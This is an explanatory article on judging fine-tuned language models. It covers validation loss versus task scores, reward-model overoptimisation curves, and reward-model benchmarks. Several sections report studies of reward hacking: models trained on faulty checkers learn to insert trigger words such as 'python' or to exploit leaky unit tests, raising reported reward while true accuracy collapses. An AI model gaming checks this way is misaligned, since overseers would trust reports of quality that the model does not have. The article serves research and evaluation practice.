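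Loss can rank versions wrongly even with one model and one training method. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) describes a sweep that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions. With AdamW, larger learning rates improved validation loss but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper proposes a new optimiser, with which lower loss generally did accompany higher accuracy, so there was an incentive to stress AdamW's failures. Still, such failures are to be expected in mathematics, where a single wrong number can spoil a solution, like the cancellation fee in the support example.

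Baseten's method of making training data also favours agreement between validation loss and the judge's scores. A model drafts an answer, an evaluator grades it and explains what is wrong, and the model revises the answer until it passes. The same evaluator later judges the fine-tuned models, so a low validation loss means a model gives high probability to text that has already passed the evaluator. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the judged score as a measure of fit to the task as specified. The broadband company's agents sometimes contradict each other or make mistakes, and a model that fits their replies closely will reproduce some of those mistakes. Baseten also has a commercial interest in the findings because it fine-tunes models for customers. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat the work on tasks from unnamed customers.

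### What extra epochs cost

In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples, each in a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule. In every combination of model, method and task, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then kept rising up to eight epochs. On the harder tasks, it rose by 40 to 120%.

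The judged score held steady or rose through eight epochs even as the loss got worse, which fits the InstructGPT and LIMA findings. Early stopping would have picked the two-epoch versions, but the judge rated the eight-epoch versions at least as good at the task they had trained on. The team did not recommend the extra epochs because the gains were too unreliable, and the extra training also had a drawback that the task score did not measure.

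The team measured how fine-tuning affected instruction-following with IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a model has followed instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight, one of the steepest declines. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, mainly on tasks with many instructions, and stayed flat on tasks that involved extracting information. They fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

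A model like this might keep writing good replies to the broadband company's usual enquiries but ignore a new rule, such as keeping replies under 100 words or no longer offering a discontinued discount. The company's 1,000 held-out enquiries would not reveal the problem, because they were collected in the same period and under the same rules as the training data.

Training on one task also made the models worse at the other three. After eight epochs, scores on the trained task had risen by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security (a pass rate that goes from 20% to 60% has risen by 0.40). The leasing score barely improved, because the starting models were already good at it. In every case, the average score on each of the untrained tasks fell, by between 0.05 and 0.44. A company that runs a separate model for each task loses little from this, but one that wants a single assistant for billing,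 repairs and sales could end up with a worse product despite a large reported gain.

Part of the damage seems to come from the learning rate. In a single extra run, the team trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate towards the end. Its validation loss was almost the same as in the matching normal run (0.13 against 0.14), but its IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. One run isn't enough to establish the cause, but it shows that two models with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in how well they still follow general instructions.

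O'Neill and colleagues recommend adding new examples instead of repeating old ones. When they replaced repeated training on 5,000 examples with the same amount of training on 10,000, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for examples with long written-out reasoning. With the number of updates fixed, more epochs on a smaller dataset gave substantially better benchmark results than fewer epochs on a larger one, for every model and data source tested.

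The two studies differed in how they measured quality as well as in the kind of data they used. Baseten's case for new examples rests mainly on validation loss, and its follow-up task scores came from only 50 answers per model. The study of long reasoning compared benchmark scores. If repetition raises both validation loss and accuracy, a team that looks only at loss will reject the better model. *Data Repetition* suggests using training token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training examples that the model predicts correctly, to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't explain why memorising examples helps a model solve new problems.

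An even longer run gave a similar result with an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. Validation loss typically reached its lowest point within the first few epochs and then climbed steadily, but the agent's success rate could keep improving much later, even on tasks harder than those it had trained on. Progress was uneven, with sharp drops at some late checkpoints, so training for as long as possible would be a poor replacement for early stopping. The paper recommends testing several checkpoints.

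### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

All these experiments judged models right after fine-tuning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning and want to know which fine-tuned model will be best afterwards. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, a single reinforcement-learning run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs, so trying every candidate would take a lot of compute. Their study used more than a million GPU hours in total and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers to each question.

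The team varied the number of SFT examples, the number of epochs and the choice of examples, then trained the resulting models with the same GRPO reinforcement learning. The 43% figure in the first section comes from their runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the better of two models after SFT could be the worse one after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, for instance, a Llama model trained on varied examples without repetition scored about 5% lower after SFT than one trained several times on fewer examples, but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

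Short solutions caused a similar reversal. Models trained on the shortest solutions in a dataset improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, because the short solutions resembled what the models already wrote and were easy to learn. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on short solutions were clearly behind. An SFT team judged by accuracy at that stage would have chosen the worse dataset.

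Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors, validation loss and pass@64. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the final accuracy each measure predicted and the accuracy the models reached. A value of 1 means the measure ranked the models perfectly.

| Measure after SFT | Llama, one dataset | Mistral, one dataset | Llama, different datasets | Mistral, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
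| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

For the first two columns, Kang and colleagues took SFT examples from one source and varied the number of examples and epochs. As the epochs increased, accuracy after SFT kept improving while validation loss rose, slowly at first and then steeply. Models with higher validation loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest discarding any candidate that has both lower accuracy and higher validation loss than another.

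Pass@64 works for a different reason. GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and pass@1 doesn't show how often a model produces such groups. Suppose model A always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while B always solves 30, solves another 50 one time in five, and never solves the last 20. Both have a pass@1 of 40%, but pass@64 is 40% for A and practically 80% for B. In groups of 16 answers, the size Kang's team used, B produces at least one correct answer to each of those 50 problems 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make these correct answers more common, but A never produces a group with both right and wrong answers to train on.

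The table omits validation loss for comparisons between datasets because those losses are not comparable. Each dataset has its own validation examples, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. A long solution full of stock phrases such as "let us check this step" can have a low average loss even if the model assigns low probability to every important number. In the Baseten sweep, the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87% of the variation in final loss, far more than the learning rate or the batch size. Even a single validation set used for all the models will favour those whose training data it most resembles.

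Pass@64 avoids this because every model answers the same questions and a program checks only the final answers, so a correct result gets credit whether the solution is short or long. It takes a lot of computing time, since the estimate needs at least 64 answers to every question, and Kang's team generated 256. It also works only when a program can check the answers, so the broadband company could use it to test answers about contract fees but not the tone of an apology.

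The study trained hundreds of models, but these correlations come from small numbers of them. For one dataset, the Llama correlations cover 16 fine-tuned models and the Mistral correlations only 10. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95, so the advantage of the other two predictors on Mistral might be partly luck. The much wider lead of pass@64 when the datasets differed is more convincing, particularly as it appeared with both Llama and Mistral. All the evidence concerns mathematics.

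Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B-base, out of the correlations because most of its versions reached similar final accuracy. Adding more SFT examples made no difference to that accuracy, but repeating the examples for more epochs lowered it. Training on the longest solutions, or on 10,000 of the longest mixed with 10,000 of the shortest, produced the best final results, while other selections gave clearly worse ones.

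The study does not establish why Qwen3 gained so little from most of its SFT. Perhaps the starting model could already write solutions like those in the examples, so SFT mainly brought out an ability earlier than reinforcement learning would have. That would fit the benefit from the longest solutions, which may have added something new, but Kang's team did not test this explanation. The two predictors have been shown to work only on models for which the choice of SFT made a clear difference. For a model like Qwen3, a team should include the version without any SFT among the candidates.

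A low loss can matter for later training too. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning began from four checkpoints of one SFT run, taken after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. Training from the first checkpoint failed to produce a model that could handle new kinds of problems. Results were much better from the second, where the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, even though the checkpoint's own accuracy had improved only moderately. They were best from the third, at a loss of about 0.05, and still good from the fourth. This was the training loss, which keeps falling when a model memorises, so it can show that SFT was too short but is less useful for showing that it was too long. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues, partly from Kang's findings, that developers should judge a checkpoint by how well it can perform after further training as well as by its current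 accuracy.

### What a rising validation loss may mean

In both large sweeps, extra epochs of SFT raised validation loss while the score on the trained task held steady or improved. The two studies' advice appears to conflict, but they measured different things next. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten tested general instruction-following and other customers' tasks, and they warn against stopping just because validation loss has started to rise. Kang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning and found that models with a higher validation loss gained less from it.

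Repeated passes over the training data may make a model narrower, which would explain both sets of results, although neither study tested this. The model would increasingly favour the wording and steps in its examples. This would do no harm on prompts like those in the training data, and might help. But held-out answers with different wording would become less probable, so validation loss would rise. The same narrowing could make the model worse at following unfamiliar instructions. It could also make a model's 16 attempts at a mathematics problem more alike, so that more groups of attempts would be entirely right or entirely wrong, giving reinforcement learning less training signal.

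A rising validation loss is a reason to look for lost abilities, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has lost. In the Baseten experiment, validation loss rose in every combination after about two epochs, but instruction-following declined in only about half of them. Some of that decline came during the first two epochs, while the loss was still falling. Instruction-following declined much more in the run with a constant learning rate, at nearly the same loss. The ALFWorld agent could improve on harder tasks long after its validation loss had started rising, though these were still household tasks of the same general kind.

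A direct test would be to measure IFEval and pass@64 on the two-epoch and eight-epoch versions of one model, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the narrowing explanation is right, the eight-epoch version should have the lower pass@64 and gain less from the reinforcement learning, even where its task score started higher. The broadband company can do the first half with little effort. It can keep both versions, compare their replies to ordinary enquiries, and then ask each to follow a few dozen new instructions that its agents never had to follow.

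## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The fine-tuning sweeps compared validation loss with a judge's score or a benchmark score, which are also proxies. If both numbers improve while the answers get worse, such a comparison won't reveal the problem. Researchers can avoid this in an artificial setting by choosing a reward that a computer can calculate for every answer, treating it as the true reward, and training a model on an imperfect copy of it. They can then measure when the two rewards diverge.

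### A reward model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive for this purpose, because each curve needs many accurate measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair was labeled as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

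Next, the team optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the proxies, scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model, and plotted the two scores against KL distance from the starting model. The gold model influenced the optimisation only through its labels, as human labellers would. The team scaled the scores so that the starting model averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

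The team optimised with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters unchanged, but the distribution of selected answers still differs from the model's usual distribution by a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

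In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that the team fitted separately for each method and proxy. A larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The formulas are fits to data and do not follow from a theory, but the one for best-of-n passed a real test. The team chose it from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

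For example, in reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the gold score is 0.5 − 0.5 log d, which is zero when log d = 1.

| KL distance in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The gold reward peaks at a distance of 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at 54.6 nats, where the model is no better than before training. Almost three quarters of the possible gain comes in the first nat. The proxy score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so it does not show where the peak is.

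Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with proxy scores two points above the mean then have gold scores that average one point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be consistently wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding longer answers well after extra words have stopped helping.

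### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimisation before the gold reward declines. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If β in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats instead of 7.4, and its peak value rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons for four epochs did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

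The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The proxy score at that distance was higher, which made the results look better than they were. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping early, which a team can do without a penalty if it knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

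The team also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, so a small gain on a strong starting model needn't mean that the training method is weak. Both models peaked at nearly the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the more capable model didn't seem to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

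KL distance is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one would be wrong for the other. The relation between proxy score and gold score was more similar across the two methods.

A developer can also collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to them. If α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to d, the formula predicts that k equal rounds gain βd log k more gold reward than a single round of length d. In the example, a single round to d = 7.39 gains nothing, while two rounds of half that length gain 2.56 in total. Gao's team calculated this effect but did not test it.

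### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO in their 2024 study of Pythia models, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, which here is the strength of the pull toward the starting model. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

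With DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance from the starting model grew. Models that were weakly constrained to stay close to the starting model did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so summary length did not fully explain it.

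The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results support a rise and fall in d, but they can't show which of the two formulas is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that constrain the model too little. If one rater prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged. The loss stays just as low if nearly all the probability moves to an answer C that no rater has seen. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many models fit it equally well, including some that often write bad answers that aren't in the dataset.

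### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The developer has M comparisons, selected without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the language model by at most K nats. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

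σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments, one about distance and one about information. Shifting a normal distribution upward by δ moves it δ²/(2σ²) nats from the original, and no other change of that size raises the average more, so a distance of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). For the second argument, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about any other answer. The developer can't do better than always picking the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. The paper also proves that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the limit.

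For example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so moving the model further than about 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit above 3.9σ. Doubling the number of comparisons would increase that distance by only 0.7 nats and the limit by about 4%.

This formula implies that the KL budget, which developers find by trial, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. But p is idealised and developers have no ready way to measure it, so the formula gives the budget's growth rate but not its size. In the theory, the gain levels off once the data are used up and does not decline, because the proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons. The decline in the measured curves therefore probably comes from real reward models misjudging unfamiliar answers, as well as from a shortage of data.

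To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, curves in √(log M) and log M fit about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. For the two larger proxies, the √(log M) curve predicted significantly better. A curve in √M was much worse for all three proxies, so the gains from more data shrink quickly, whichever logarithmic formula is right.

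The experiment only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written. It used no reinforcement learning or human labels, and each curve is based on ten proxies.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

The same design works for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers train a model on a faulty checker and measure its progress with a correct one. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

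Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, entirely at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Learning in GRPO depends on the difference, which is 0.7 where a perfect checker would give 1. In general the difference is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

As long as J is positive, the model should learn in the right direction, only more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor.)

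Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker gave reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Another study, with a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, found accuracy losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. So random errors can lower final accuracy as well as delay it, and J alone doesn't predict by how much. Some Qwen models improve even with completely random rewards, which makes good results under a noisy checker hard to interpret.

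Mistakes in real checkers are rarely random. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2", and a weak set of unit tests accepts the same faulty program whenever the model writes it. Consistently rejecting correct answers usually does less harm than consistently accepting wrong ones, because the model can learn to avoid the rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested an extreme checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the task.

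### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A checker that consistently accepts wrong answers can be much worse. Egashira and colleagues trained the same two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A correct checker is easy to write for this task, so they could introduce an error into the checker and still measure true accuracy at every step. They set the difficulty so that the models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with the correct checker.

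In one version, the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that pass@1 was 85.6% after training with the correct checker and 0.6% after training with this one. At the start, an ordinary answer earned 0.2 on average and an answer containing "python" always earned 1, so training made "python" more common. The models wrote code that looked like Python, followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

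The damage was smaller when the checker accepted every answer containing a different word, "Certainly". The models opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but pass@1 stopped rising at 64.3%. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so learning stopped. The reported reward would have been close to perfect in both cases.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average group-normalised advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the correct checker. A negative value means that these answers tend to be worse than the others in their group. The researchers then repeated the experiment with various three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common ones with a positive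 value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training and did no harm. Developers could calculate this quantity before training, but only for triggers they already suspect.

A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training on it will turn out. In another version of the experiment, the checker accepted any number within a certain relative error of the right answer, and accuracy levelled off too low. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made strictly fewer mistakes, but training on it ended worse, especially for the OLMo model, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

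Occasional use of a correct checker can limit the damage. Using one at every tenth step turned most of the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model usually kept writing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Similar failures occur without planted words. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language model checked the answers and tended to accept those that began like a chain of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

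### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a checker that developers use, the unit tests in MBPP. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version adds about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang chose the main analysis before the experiment and scored every model with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

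The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both versions beat the starting model by 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. The reward was higher with the original tests because they were easier, and the model was no better. A team that compared the two runs by reward would have preferred the original tests for the wrong reason, though the choice would have made very little difference to held-out performance.

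Wrong programs that passed the original tests did not become more common during training, even when it was extended to 800 steps. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. If every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in about 12% of the groups that had any passing program.

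No single habit is rewarded on every task because of the errors in these tests, as the word "python" was. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually fails those for another, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest cluster of accepted errors were all different. This probably explains much of the contrast with the arithmetic experiment, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is not controlled. Zhang's models were small and his training runs short. A larger model might find a general trick, such as recognising what the tests check.

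A simple audit can find weak tests before training. Zhang had the starting model write 16 programs for each task and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training was 0.80. The audit requires a better set of tests, but these only have to be run on a small sample of programs, not at every training step.

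### The curve that nobody sees in practice

In these studies the true reward is a model or a rule. Gao's gold model came from InstructGPT and matches human choices only roughly, so a model at the peak of the gold curve may already be past the peak for human readers. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture and may share some mistakes. If so, the gap between their scores understates the gap between a proxy's scores and people's judgments. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among the limits of their design, and note that labelers can also prefer answers that only appear to do what the labelers want.

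Even the extra unit tests were an unreliable standard. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the main experiment and could confirm that 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of a defective test, an input that the task ruled out, or a time limit.

The evidence on checkers is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

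An ordinary project has no gold curve. If the broadband company trains its support model on a reward model, it will see the reward and the KL distance rise, but it can't tell from either number whether the model has passed its peak. The values of α and β from another project won't help much, since they depend on the reward model and the training method. The company can instead save several checkpoints and ask agents who did not label the training pairs to compare each checkpoint's replies with those of the starting model. A few hundred comparisons per checkpoint would reveal a large decline, though not the exact peak. But if these agents also overlook the invented refund rule, the curve from their comparisons will keep rising while customers get worse advice.

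## Tests of the judges: reward models, language models and people

When no program can check a model's replies, the only evidence of improvement is that a judge prefers the new replies to the old ones. The judge can be a reward model, a general language model with grading instructions, or a person. Researchers test judges by having them choose between answers of known quality, by comparing their choices with those of people, or by training models on their judgments and evaluating the results.

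### What a reward-model benchmark measures

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with several answers of known quality. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from people's real conversations with AI systems. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time on these.

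The researchers had to establish the right answers separately for each of six areas. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked each answer. For mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer of several models and checked every item by hand. For factual questions, two language models had to agree, so this part of the benchmark itself depends on language-model judges.

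One area tests reward models on questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of scores among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a language model to say "red" every time.

### Does a higher score produce a better model?

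Malik and colleagues first tried the reward models on best-of-n sampling. A fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relation for code and mathematics. Malik's team chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, so it made little difference which one a reward model picked.

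The team then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on the same Tülu model, whose average score on nine benchmarks was 54.1 before training. The table shows six of these reward models. The last two columns are based on different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
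| Built from Tülu, highest-scoring recipe from the SFT model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built from Tülu, high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built from Tülu, high learning rate, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from Tülu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built from Tülu, preference data with other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

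Nine reward models built from Tülu models and trained on suitable prompts had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but all led to similar results, between 59.5 and 60.7. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pre-trained model, so a difference in post-training alone can make a reward model unsuitable.

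Over all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of +0.72 between the benchmark and the result of reinforcement learning. But Malik's team deliberately trained three of them on reversed preferences, and without those three the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but in this experiment it didn't help in choosing among the working ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They tested only one starting model, so a mismatch between the reward model and the model being trained could do more or less harm with other starting models.

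### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these distances through the reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current language model's answers to one prompt.

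Suppose the support model answers an enquiry in three equally likely ways, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, which reverses the best two. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, the true reward at first rises 40 times as fast with the second reward model, mainly because it scores the worst answer far below the others. But if training with the second reward model continues, the support model ends up giving the answer worth 0.5 every time, and the average true reward falls back to where it started.

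Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help a reward model whose scores differ mainly between answers that the language model almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the scores are ten times closer together, the variance is 100 times smaller and the lower limit on training time is about 4.6 times higher. They also prove that which of two reward models is better for training can depend on the language model, since different language models write different answers.

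In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five proxies on its labels. The proxies correctly ordered 59 to 66% of pairs of answers from the starting model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. The team made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies, and the true reward rose much more slowly when the team used it to train the language model.

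After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the starting model's own answers and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures cover only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy's correlation is so low partly because they included the squeezed model. Accuracy also matters more in long runs. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, as in other cases of overoptimisation.

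Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results much better than reinforcement learning results. Before training, the broadband company can have its starting model write ten replies to each of 100 enquiries, check how far apart the reward model's scores are, and ask agents whether they agree with the order.

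### Reward models and the votes of users

Benchmark averages may not match what users prefer, so Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used votes from users to compare reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used each set of scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. It then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The best copy finished 38 points above the starting model on the site's scale, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine copies finished slightly below the starting model, though by less than the margin of error.

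The best predictor of a copy's score was its reward model's accuracy on individual human choices, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories than to its average, perhaps because a language model may exploit any weak area during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the copies' scores, at least among these leading reward models.

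With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures in many categories, so the best result was probably partly due to chance. The human choices in the benchmark and the votes on the finished models both came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that matches the preferences of that site's visitors would do well on both, but this doesn't show that it would suit customers with a broken connection.

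### What a win rate depends on

The choice of opponent can change how large an improvement in win rate looks. If a new model beats the starting model in 60% of comparisons, its win rate is 10 points above the 50% expected between equal models. But suppose both are compared with a much stronger model that the starting model beats only 12% of the time. Under the usual statistical model for such contests, the new model would beat it about 17% of the time, so the same improvement would look like a gain of 5 points.

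The win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If the support model wins 70% of comparisons on billing questions and 40% on line faults, its win rate is 64% on a test with four billing questions for every question about a line fault. With the proportions reversed, it is 46%.

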